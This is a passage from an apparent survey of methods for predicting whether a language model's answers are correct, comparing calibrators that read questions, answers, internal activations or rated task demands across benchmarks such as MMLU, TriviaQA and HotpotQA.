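Adding the embeddings raised ECE by about three percentage points. Shuffling removed most of this increase, which supports the explanation that the calibrator had memorised its training tasks. But even the shuffled embeddings were slightly worse than using none. Dhar and colleagues suspect that two inputs can have similar embeddings without being similarly hard for the model.

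This result is compatible with the gains that Zhang, Gong and Choi found. Dhar and colleagues tested only on new tasks, where memorising old ones does not help, and their embeddings came from a separate model. CalibFormer's other features also show how accurate the language model is on the current task, which is the main thing a calibrator would learn from recognising the dataset. The comparison uses ECE and Brier scores, not AUROC, so it does not separately measure how embeddings affect the ranking of answers.

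### Questions about images

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) compared inputs more completely in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, which studies models that answer questions about pictures. They trained small neural networks on 86,000 held-out questions, far more than the 3,200 in the reading-comprehension tests, to predict how accurate a target model's answers would be. The networks received different combinations of the target model's answer probabilities and internal vectors. The table shows results for a target model called CLIP-ViL.

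| Calibrator's inputs | Risk–coverage area | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 24.91 | 0.00% |
| Question | 14.06 | 0.02% |
| Answer probabilities | 10.77 | 5.08% |
| Answer probabilities and question | 10.55 | 8.97% |
| Answer probabilities and image, as processed with the question | 10.45 | 12.34% |
| All of these, and a joint vector for image and question | 10.43 | 12.92% |

(The last row uses only the version of the image vector that the model computes with the question.)

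The target model's accuracy was about 70%, so a random ranking would have an area of about 30. The question alone was therefore quite informative, but useless for a system that could tolerate only 1% wrong answers. Adding the question to the answer probabilities improved the area by only 0.22 points, while coverage at 1% risk rose from 5.1% to 9.0%. These coverage figures are noisy because Whitehead and colleagues measured them on 22,000 questions and from a single training run. At that sample size, 5% coverage at 1% risk is about 1,100 answers with the equivalent of 11 errors.

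Some of the full calibrator's advantage over MaxProb did not require the input, so comparing it with MaxProb alone would overstate the benefit of the richer inputs. Whitehead and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which adjusts the raw score of each possible answer separately. On the test set, CLIP-ViL's coverage at 1% risk was 6.8% with MaxProb, 12.4% with vector scaling and 15.7% with the full calibrator. Across their four target models, vector scaling gave between 15% and 75% of the full calibrator's improvement over MaxProb.

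Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, extended the work to mixtures of ordinary questions and adversarial questions, which are written to fool such models. When 10% of the questions were adversarial, their largest target model could answer 1.3% of questions at 1% risk using MaxProb and 25.4% using their best calibrator. The area under the risk-coverage curve improved much less, from 8.26 to 7.17.

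When a calibrator also received an explicit measure of how unusual each input was, the area hardly changed, going from 9.29 to 9.27. Either the internal vectors already contained that information, or it did not help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Dancette and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using a medium-sized target model and ordinary questions. To label the target model's own training questions, they trained other copies of the model on parts of the data and marked those copies' answers to the rest. With all the data, the calibrator had an area of 6.98, compared with 7.79 for MaxProb. With 5% of the data, roughly 29,000 questions, its area was 7.71, so most of the improvement had disappeared. More of the improvement in coverage at 1% risk remained. Coverage was 27.7% with all the data and 22.6% with 5% of it, compared with 14.9% for MaxProb.

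## Reading the answer as well as the question

The target model's scores and internal vectors help a calibrator because they record how the model processed a question. The model's answer is also such a record, and it is available even when the model's owner reveals nothing else. A calibrator that reads only the question has to give the same confidence to a right answer and a wrong answer. Reading the answer as well lets the calibrator compare it with what it learned in training and detect hesitant wording or a mistake in the working.

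A simple calculation shows how much the comparison can be worth. Suppose a target model gets 70% of four-option questions right, and the calibrator is a language model that would get 80% right. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The two models then choose the same option on 58% of questions, and the target model is right on 97% of those. On the remaining questions it is right only 33% of the time. If a is the chance that the calibrator agrees with a right answer and b is the chance that it agrees with a wrong one, a calibrator that only reports agreement or disagreement has

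AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

Here the calibrator agrees with 80% of the target model's correct answers (a = 0.80) and 6.7% of its wrong ones (b = 0.067), so its AUROC is 0.87, although it has learned nothing about the target model. A weaker calibrator that gets only half the questions right has an AUROC of 0.67. Shared mistakes also lower AUROC, which falls to 0.65 if the stronger calibrator agrees with half of the target model's wrong answers. A model that checks its own answers by repeating them agrees with all of them, right or wrong, and has an AUROC of 0.5.

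### A calibrator trained on eight models' answers

Xiao and colleagues gave the same MMLU questions to eight target models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model supplied about 10,000 training examples and 3,500 test examples, so the combined training set had about 80,000. All eight models had the same test questions, so the calibrator could not have seen a test question during training with another model's answer.

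Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on this set and called the result a generalized correctness model. Its yes-or-no prompt was like the one in their question-only version but included the target model's full response. They also trained a specific calibrator for each target model on only that model's answers. The simplest baseline was P(True), the probability that a language model without this training assigns to "yes".

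The training settings had a large effect on calibration. In a specific calibrator for Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 0.146 with weight updates after every example, 0.025 with updates after every 16, and 0.102 with updates after every 128.

The table gives AUROC on MMLU and on Spider, where the target model has to turn a question into a database query. For Spider, the shared calibrator learned from six target models instead of eight.

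| Calibrator | Llama3.1-8B, MMLU | Gemma3-27B, MMLU | Llama3.1-8B, Spider | Qwen2.5-7B, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.807 | 0.707 | 0.891 | 0.810 |
| Untrained Qwen3-32B, shown five similar marked answers | 0.862 | 0.796 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Specific | 0.857 | 0.811 | 0.901 | 0.838 |
| Shared | 0.890 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.891 |

The shared calibrator had a higher AUROC than the specific one for all eight target models on MMLU, by 0.041 on average. Part of this advantage comes from longer training, because Xiao and colleagues gave the shared calibrator eight times as much training as each specific one. When they trained both kinds until they began to overfit, the AUROC for Llama3.1-8B was 0.894 with the specific calibrator and 0.912 with the shared one. The gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.018, but the other models' answers still seem to help.

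For Llama3.1-8B on Spider, training improved the probabilities more than the ranking. P(True) already ranked the model's queries well, and the specific calibrator raised AUROC by only 0.010, but it cut ECE from 0.352 to 0.028.

### What the answer adds

Xiao and colleagues tested which parts of the input mattered by training calibrators on the question alone, the question with the chosen option, and the question with the full response. The table gives AUROC on MMLU.

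| Calibrator's input | Specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The full-response scores match those for Llama3.1-8B in the previous table. In that table, P(True), which sees the answer, had an AUROC of 0.807 without any training on marked answers. Both question-only calibrators scored lower, even after training on thousands of them.

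More than half of the improvement comes from giving the calibrator just the letter of the chosen option. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the calibrator's own knowledge of the subject, which lets it judge whether that option is plausible. They attribute the further gain from the full response to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". That explanation is incomplete, because the responses also contain working, and those to mathematics questions often exceed 1,000 tokens. The calibrator may have found errors in the working, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of hesitant wording.

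The calibrator depended little on the target model's name. Removing the name from the input of the version that received the chosen option lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, though accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the role of the answer by replacing the target model's answers in the training data with incorrect options while keeping the original right-or-wrong labels. A calibrator trained on this data can learn which questions the target model tends to get wrong, but not how to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It matched a small network trained on a language model's frozen internal vectors but did much worse than a calibrator trained on the real answers, so both the question and the answer help predict correctness.

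### Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

If a model had private knowledge of its own mistakes, it would make the best calibrator for its own answers. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. From the question alone, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success with 78.2% accuracy. Neither was more accurate than a calibrator that always predicts success, so AUROC is more informative.

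| Target model | Calibrator | AUROC, question only | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When the models saw only the question, Qwen2.5-72B had a small advantage in predicting its own success and Llama3-70B had none. When they also saw the response, Qwen2.5-72B was better at predicting whether either model's answer was correct. It also got more MMLU questions right, 83.5% against 78.3% for Llama3-70B. Its better predictions fit the calculation above, in which a calibrator separates right answers from wrong ones more easily if it gets more questions right and makes different mistakes from the target model. Seeing the response raised Qwen2.5-72B's AUROC by 0.122 on Llama3-70B's answers and by 0.075 on its own.

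The pattern held for smaller models. Xiao and colleagues had five models judge their own and one another's answers without training them for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own, but it did worse on its own answers than on any other model's, as did Gemma3-4B. When they trained three sizes of Gemma 3 as calibrators, the 4B model predicted its own correctness with 68.7% accuracy and the 27B model with 83.1%. Kapoor and colleagues had earlier found that Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

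Some evidence points the other way. As the previous section described, Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own vectors for a question had an advantage when two models disagreed on a factual question. The advantage is small. In a version of the test that included a 32-billion-weight model, it was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, averaged over layers. It was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from the model recalling a particular fact. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations do, but it did not test whether they predict correctness.

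These results do not show that the target model's scores are redundant. Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model judges its own text better than another model does, and they gave neither judge the token probabilities from the run that produced the answer.

A calibrator that mainly checks answers should also work on models it has never seen. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the shared calibrator had an AUROC of 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, an unseen model, compared with 0.853 for a calibrator trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. On Qwen3-32B, also unseen, the two were about equal (0.877 and 0.876). Their calibrator trained on MMLU also ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a model-specific one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 and 0.895).

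### The missing baseline

Xiao and colleagues show that a full-text calibrator can work well, but they did not compare it with a feature-based one, such as a random forest trained on token probabilities and response lengths. Their baselines were untrained yes-or-no probabilities, known as P(True), confidence that a model states in words, and other text calibrators. The large gains over P(True) therefore reflect both reading the text and training on 10,000 or more graded answers, which a random forest could also have used.

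*LLM Microscope* has the opposite gap. It trained random forests on numbers from inside the target model, but compared them only with prompting the model for its confidence. The most successful set of numbers described the next-token prediction derived from each layer's activations, such as how uncertain that prediction was and how highly it ranked the token the model eventually produced. On TriviaQA, the forest predicted LLaMA-2-13B's correctness with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for the model's stated confidence and 59.1% for always predicting the more common outcome. For LLaMA-3-8B, however, stated confidence was slightly more accurate, at 78.9% against the forest's 78.2%. The paper did not test a tuned text calibrator, which might have beaten both.

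### APRICOT

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) came closer to a direct test in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*. Their method, APRICOT, used DeBERTaV3, a BERT-style transformer, as a calibrator that read both the question and the target model's answer. They trained it on about 12,000 examples and tested it on 1,500. The baseline was the likelihood that the target model assigned to its answer, adjusted for length.

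APRICOT also changes the training labels. Ulmer and colleagues grouped similar questions, such as three about how many fluid ounces are in an imperial pint, and labelled each question with the target model's accuracy on its group. If the model got two of the three right, all three received the label 0.67. Most groups had three questions, so each answer's own correctness still made up a third of its label in those groups.

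The two datasets were TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. The table gives AUROC.

| Target model and dataset | Answer likelihood | Question only, group labels | Question and answer, group labels | Question and answer, plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
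| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

With group labels, the answer-aware calibrator had the highest AUROC in every row. Including the answer raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.12 in three of the rows but by only 0.01 for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 got 85% of those questions right, and a calibrator much weaker than its target model has little knowledge to check such answers against. With plain right-or-wrong labels, the calibrator did worse than the answer's likelihood in that row.

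The question-only calibrator did about as well as the likelihood in three of the four rows, whereas the 2022 BERT calibrator, which received only the input text, did much worse than MaxProb. One reason may be that the likelihood of a free-text answer is a poorer confidence score than the probability of a class label, because it depends partly on how many ways the answer can be worded.

More text did not always help. With Vicuna as the target model, adding its step-by-step reasoning lowered AUROC from 0.83 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.82 to 0.74 on CoQA. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, found a gain from the full response, perhaps because their calibrator was a much larger language model that could make better use of the reasoning.

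APRICOT is good evidence that a text calibrator with access to the answer can beat the target model's likelihood. But likelihood is only one feature, and Ulmer and colleagues did not test a forest that combined it with others.

### Tuned text models against probabilities and activations

In the comparison by Kapoor and colleagues described earlier, a tuned language model did better than a classifier using the same model's frozen vectors, especially on free-form answers. On multiple-choice questions, the classifier still beat untrained methods. General-purpose sentence embeddings did about as well as the frozen vectors, so those vectors may have held little information beyond the content of the text.

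Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report a smaller performance gap between the two kinds of calibrator. Their target model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning to reason about HotpotQA questions before answering. They removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the evidence was often incomplete. The text calibrator started from the same base model and read the question, the reasoning and the answer. They compared it with a linear classifier on the target model's final-layer activations and with the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

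| Method | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Text calibrator, cross-entropy loss | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Text calibrator, squared-error loss | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

On HotpotQA, a single number from the target model ranked its answers better than a tuned text calibrator with 7 billion parameters. This is the clearest recent evidence against the idea that a large enough text calibrator makes the model's probabilities unnecessary. The calibrator did worse despite the further advantage that its input was missing the same paragraphs as the target model's.

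The answer probabilities were far too high because the target model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, then gives each token a probability close to 1 when it writes the answer out. Damani and colleagues did not adjust these probabilities using graded answers, so the text calibrator's much lower ECE is a weaker advantage than it looks.

The marking may have favoured the answer probability, because an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. An unusually worded answer is likely both to have a low probability and to be marked wrong. On the six other datasets, the answer probability and the better text calibrator had the same AUROC. The linear classifier used only one layer, so its poor result is weak evidence about activations in general.

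A third approach did better on datasets other than HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues trained another copy of the base model to state its confidence q along with its answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that value and q. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets. This is not a strict comparison of calibrators, because the two target models gave different answers, though their accuracy was similar.

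### Judging an answer from its first words

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared more methods on a smaller scale. The target model has 2.6 billion weights and passes each token through its layers four times. It answered artificial logic puzzles, in which it had to judge from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Each calibrator used the first 48 tokens of the response, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The test set had 412 answers, only 45 of them wrong.

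| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average and lowest token log-probability | 0.515 |
| Tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading the text | 0.552 |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.641 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.758 |
| Tuned DeBERTaV3, reading the text | 0.770 |

The best text calibrator matched the activations, and both did far better than the token probabilities. But the text calibrator's result depended heavily on how responses were graded. Some responses state more than one final answer, and when Kirin graded these by the first instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the activations' AUROC was 0.777.

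The token probabilities were also a weak baseline. Two facts about the puzzle, the number of steps in its proof and the length of the prompt, gave an AUROC of 0.686 on their own. Kirin therefore ran a second test on 1,164 harder puzzles. A classifier using the two token scores and six facts about the puzzle had an AUROC of 0.681, and one using the activations had 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but with only 59 wrong answers in the test set, the improvement could be due to chance. One of the six facts was which option was correct, which would not be available to a calibrator in real use.

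Those features mostly measured how hard a puzzle was. To remove difficulty from the comparison, Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle and counted how often each method scored the right one higher. The features did so in 52% of pairs, hardly better than guessing, compared with 74% for the activations and 72% for DeBERTa. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 75%, so the difference between the two attempts was visible in the choice of words. The test had only 73 pairs, too few to rank the three better methods. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the activations did well mainly when the wrong response reached its answer first (76%, compared with 52% otherwise). The early words of a response may therefore show when the model is about to answer too soon.

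## Predicting correctness on unfamiliar tasks

Developers often need a calibrator for types of questions for which they have no marked answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tested calibrators for this purpose using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, chemistry, olympiad mathematics and logic puzzles. Their 15 target models, all now far behind the best models, ranged from OpenAI's Babbage-002, which got 10.2% of the questions right, to o1, which got 84.3%.

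For each target model, they trained three calibrators:

- a random forest that receives 19 ratings of what the question demands
- a random forest that receives the average of the question's GloVe word embeddings (GloVe assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, so the average ignores word order)
- LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on the question text.

All three are question-only, so unlike in the 2022 test by Varshney and colleagues, the forests do not have the target model's output probabilities.

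### Rating what a question demands

GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person would need to answer it). Each step up a scale is meant to reduce the number of people who could answer the question to about a tenth. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, which is 75 for a question with four options.

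One question asks for a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, and 4 for natural sciences. It rated the question 3 for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, 2 for quantitative reasoning, and 0 for social science and spatial reasoning. The forest receives only these scores, without any details about the patient.

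To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. There were some odd exceptions, such as a question about the results of fertilisation that the researchers rated 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o rated 4.

### The three calibrators compared

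Zhou and colleagues tested the calibrators in three settings. For familiar data, the training set included other questions from the same tasks. For held-out tasks, they removed whole tasks from training, such as the law questions in MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU). The training set could still include other tasks from the same benchmark. For held-out benchmarks, they removed the entire benchmark. The table gives AUROC followed by ECE, averaged over the 15 target models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

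| Calibrator | Familiar data | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest with demand ratings | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Forest with word embeddings | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on the text | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

The text calibrator and the ratings forest ranked questions equally well on familiar data. The text calibrator had the higher AUROC for ten of the 15 target models, the forest for four, and they tied on one. The forest had the higher AUROC for 13 of the 15 models on held-out tasks and for all 15 on held-out benchmarks. The forest's AUROC fell by 0.092 from familiar data to held-out benchmarks, while the text calibrator's fell by 0.148.

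The forest's probabilities were also more accurate than the text calibrator's in every setting and for every target model. This matters most on a new benchmark, where the text calibrator's ECE was 0.121 and a developer may have no graded answers to correct the probabilities with.

The weighted averages obscure a difference between conventional models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On held-out benchmarks, the forest's lead in AUROC averaged 0.08 for the nine conventional models but only 0.02 for the six reasoning models. For o1, the forest's AUROC was 0.710 against 0.704. Zhou and colleagues think the benchmarks contain too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail, since those models often succeed even at level 5. Today's leading models are reasoning models much stronger than o1, so the smaller lead is probably the better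 guide to them, at least until someone extends the scales.

*Nature* published the study in 2026, with almost the same results for the ratings forest. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published version, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predicting how models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure looks like a mislabelled AUROC. The forest's AUROC on familiar questions was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for LLaMA-3.1-405B, and its probabilities for GPT-4o imply an accuracy of only about 83% even on those questions.

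### Whether the text calibrator learned spurious cues

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the ratings forest is less likely to overfit to spurious features, which predict success in the training benchmarks but not elsewhere. Suppose that most training questions beginning "Let ABC be a triangle" come from mathematics olympiads. A text calibrator could learn to give low confidence to any question with that opening, and would then give too little confidence to an easy geometry question from a school exam. The forest would receive a low quantitative reasoning rating for the easy question and could give it high confidence.

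They inferred this explanation from their results and did not test it directly, but it fits the findings of Dhar and colleagues and of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that text embeddings transferred poorly to new tasks. Surface cues can also be quite informative within a benchmark. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested a deliberately weak classifier that used only surface features. On three of six benchmarks, it predicted a model's correctness about as well as or better than the model's own confidence, measured by asking the model 20 times.

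The text calibrator's ECE also nearly tripled on new benchmarks, from 0.043 to 0.121. If the calibrator had simply lacked useful cues there, it could have predicted the target model's average accuracy, and its ECE over all the benchmarks together would have stayed fairly low. It must have given many high or low probabilities that turned out to be wrong, as one would expect if it relied on misleading cues.

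Some of this overconfidence may come from Zhou and colleagues training the calibrator with three passes through the training questions, compared with one for Xiao and colleagues. Even on familiar data, the text calibrator gave GPT-4o a probability of success above 0.9 on 8,040 of the 16,108 questions, compared with 5,615 for the ratings forest. More cautious training might have narrowed the gap in ECE, and perhaps the gap in AUROC.

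The scoring may also exaggerate the fall in AUROC. The embedding forest had an average AUROC of 0.480 on held-out benchmarks, and only 0.398 for GPT-4o. Scoring predictions from different held-out benchmarks together can produce an AUROC well below 0.5 even if the calibrator ignores the questions. For example, a target model might be right on 80% of one benchmark and 40% of another of equal size, while the calibrator always outputs the average accuracy in its training data. When the easy benchmark is held out, the calibrator outputs 0.4 for every question because it trained only on the hard one, and when the hard benchmark is held out, it outputs 0.8. Scoring both sets of predictions together gives an AUROC of 0.29.

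With 20 benchmarks the training averages differ much less, but they still tend to rank the held-out benchmarks in the wrong order, because leaving out an easy benchmark lowers the average and leaving out a hard one raises it. If Zhou and colleagues scored the predictions for different held-out benchmarks together, this wrong order would lower the AUROC of any calibrator that falls back on averages when a question is unfamiliar, which could include the text calibrator. Its lower AUROC would then partly reflect a lack of useful cues rather than misleading ones.

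A cleaner test would vary a question's wording or format, keep its difficulty the same, and measure how much the calibrator's confidence changes. In a small test of this kind on the ratings, reported in the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. The new ratings agreed almost perfectly with the old ones, at 0.92 on the agreement index.

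### The language model behind the ratings

The main complication is that the ratings also come from a transformer that reads the full text. GPT-4o received each question with the description of a scale, reasoned step by step, and then gave a score, producing 289,944 ratings across all the scales. The comparison is therefore mainly between two ways of summarising text. A large general-purpose model rates the text on scales that people designed, while a small model learns its own summary from right-or-wrong labels.

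This makes it hard to tell whether the forest did better because of the questionnaire or because GPT-4o is a much more capable reader than LLaMA-3.1-8B. In a useful test in the supplement, Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the rater with either DeepSeek-V3, another large model, or LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the text calibrator. The table gives the weighted AUROC.

| Calibrator | Familiar data | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
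|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, rated by GPT-4o | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Forest, rated by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| Forest, rated by LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

With a rater of the same size, the forest was worse than the text calibrator on familiar data and on held-out tasks. It was still better on held-out benchmarks, but its lead fell from 0.055 to 0.022. More than half of the original lead therefore seems to come from using a stronger model to read the questions.

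On held-out benchmarks, the forest with the small rater had a higher AUROC than the text calibrator for all nine conventional models. The text calibrator had the higher AUROC for five of the six reasoning models, and the two were almost level on the sixth (0.684 and 0.685).

The forest kept its advantage in ECE. With the small rater, its ECE on held-out benchmarks was 0.042, about a third of the text calibrator's. The forest may be less prone to overconfidence because its input is only nineteen coarse numbers, though the text calibrator's training settings could also explain part of the difference.

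Nobody in these comparisons fine-tuned a model as large as GPT-4o on the question text, or gave a text calibrator both the question and the ratings. The second experiment would take little extra work once the ratings exist, and it would show whether the text contains useful information that the ratings leave out. The text did contain useful extra information when Zhang, Gong and Choi added embeddings to their 17 features.

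GPT-4o was also one of the 15 target models, so its ratings might have reflected its own difficulties with a question. This seems to have had little effect. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict no matter which model did the rating, and it was no more likely to fail on questions where its ratings differed from the researchers'.

### Whether a few ratings do most of the work

A forest with 19 inputs might get most of its accuracy from two or three of them. Unguessability is a likely candidate, because a model that does not know the answer to a four-option question will still be right about a quarter of the time by guessing. A text calibrator could also learn how guessable a question is from its format.

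Zhou and colleagues shuffled each rating in turn and measured how much worse the forest's predictions became. Predictions worsened most when they shuffled the rating for how far a question requires someone to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Unguessability came second, followed by knowledge of formal sciences (such as mathematics and computer science), abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. They then trained some forests on subsets of the ratings and others on a single overall difficulty score from 1 to 5, which GPT-4o assigned without being given a description of the levels.

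| Ratings used | Familiar data | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except unguessability, atypicality and volume | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only unguessability, atypicality and volume | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty score | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

(The supplement's captions for the difficulty score appear to swap the two held-out settings, and the table corrects for this.)

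Unguessability, atypicality and volume do not measure any ability or field of knowledge, but a forest using only these three ratings predicted GPT-4o's correctness on held-out benchmarks about as well as the text calibrator did (AUROC 0.741 against 0.740). It did much worse than the text calibrator for o1 (0.598 against 0.704). Removing the three from the full set lowered AUROC on held-out benchmarks by only 0.016, so the other ratings can largely make up for them.

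Outside benchmarks, people rarely give a chatbot a list of possible answers, so unguessability would be close to 100 for nearly every question and would no longer help to distinguish between them. The forest's score without the three ratings, 0.731, is a better estimate of how well the method would work on such questions.

On held-out benchmarks, a single difficulty score from GPT-4o predicted correctness about as well as a text calibrator made by fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B on about 14,000 marked answers. The AUROC was 0.699 for the difficulty score and 0.692 for the text calibrator. Detailed ratings raised the AUROC by another 0.05 over the single score.

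Even with a capable rater, the scales also need to relate to why models fail. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same questions using Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, and a taxonomy of tasks such as summarising and reviewing. On held-out benchmarks, forests using these ratings had AUROCs of 0.582 and 0.558, respectively.

The ratings can even predict success without a forest. Zhou and colleagues estimated each target model's ability aᵢ on each scale, defined as the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. They then compared the abilities with the question's demands dᵢ using the formula

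S = [(σ(a₁ − d₁)ʳ + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)ʳ + gʳ) / 19]^(1/r),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and g is the chance of guessing correctly. LLaMA-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and the medical question demands 4, so that term starts from σ(0.3) = 0.57. Setting r to 0.25 gives low values more influence than an ordinary average would, which makes sense because lacking one ability can be enough to fail.

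The formula had an AUROC of 0.757 across all the questions. Because the abilities came from these same questions, the fair comparison is with the forest's 0.839 on familiar data. The forest's extra flexibility helped, but the ratings already contained much of the predictive power.

### Later tests on new benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, ran a related test on AI agents. They collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, web navigation and cybersecurity. Instead of predicting whether one target model would succeed, they predicted each task's difficulty β, estimated from the agents' results with the model

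P(agent succeeds) = σ(θ − β),

where θ is the agent's ability.

They also showed how AUROC can mislead in this setting. Assigning the same difficulty to every task gave an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Assigning every task its benchmark's average difficulty gave 0.806, although this doesn't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark. Zhou and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each target model, so differences in strength between models can't inflate it, but differences in difficulty between benchmarks could still do so.

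To avoid both, Krsteski and Meyer measured difficulty relative to the other tasks in the same benchmark and reported rank correlations, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. Before any agent attempted a task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a passage of reasoning about it, and some of their features came from this passage. They embedded the passage and measured how uncertain a smaller language model was when predicting each token in it.

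| Features | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Token uncertainty | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

In both studies, embeddings transfer badly to new benchmarks, and features that describe a task's difficulty more directly transfer better. But Krsteski and Meyer's results show much weaker transfer overall. If difficulties are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.225 means ordering about 58% of task pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

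The gap may exist because agent tasks are harder to judge in advance. Another possible reason is that the AUROC of 0.747 for demand ratings partly reflects their ability to tell easy benchmarks from hard ones. That ability is useful to a company whose users ask many kinds of question, but less useful for finding likely failures within a single new task. Krsteski and Meyer did not test demand ratings or a fine-tuned text calibrator, so their study cannot show which would do better on agent tasks.

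Research on routing, in which a system sends each question to one of several models, also suggests that predictors rely heavily on broad differences between subjects. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) cites large evaluations in which routers did about as well as a rule that assigns each dataset its best model. A router that has mainly learned which model suits which dataset has little basis for choosing a model for a new dataset. The paper's own predictor, which estimates answer length from a small model's activations, saved money without new labels on four of seven new benchmarks. Length is related to difficulty mainly in mathematics and coding, so this is only indirect evidence about predicting correctness.

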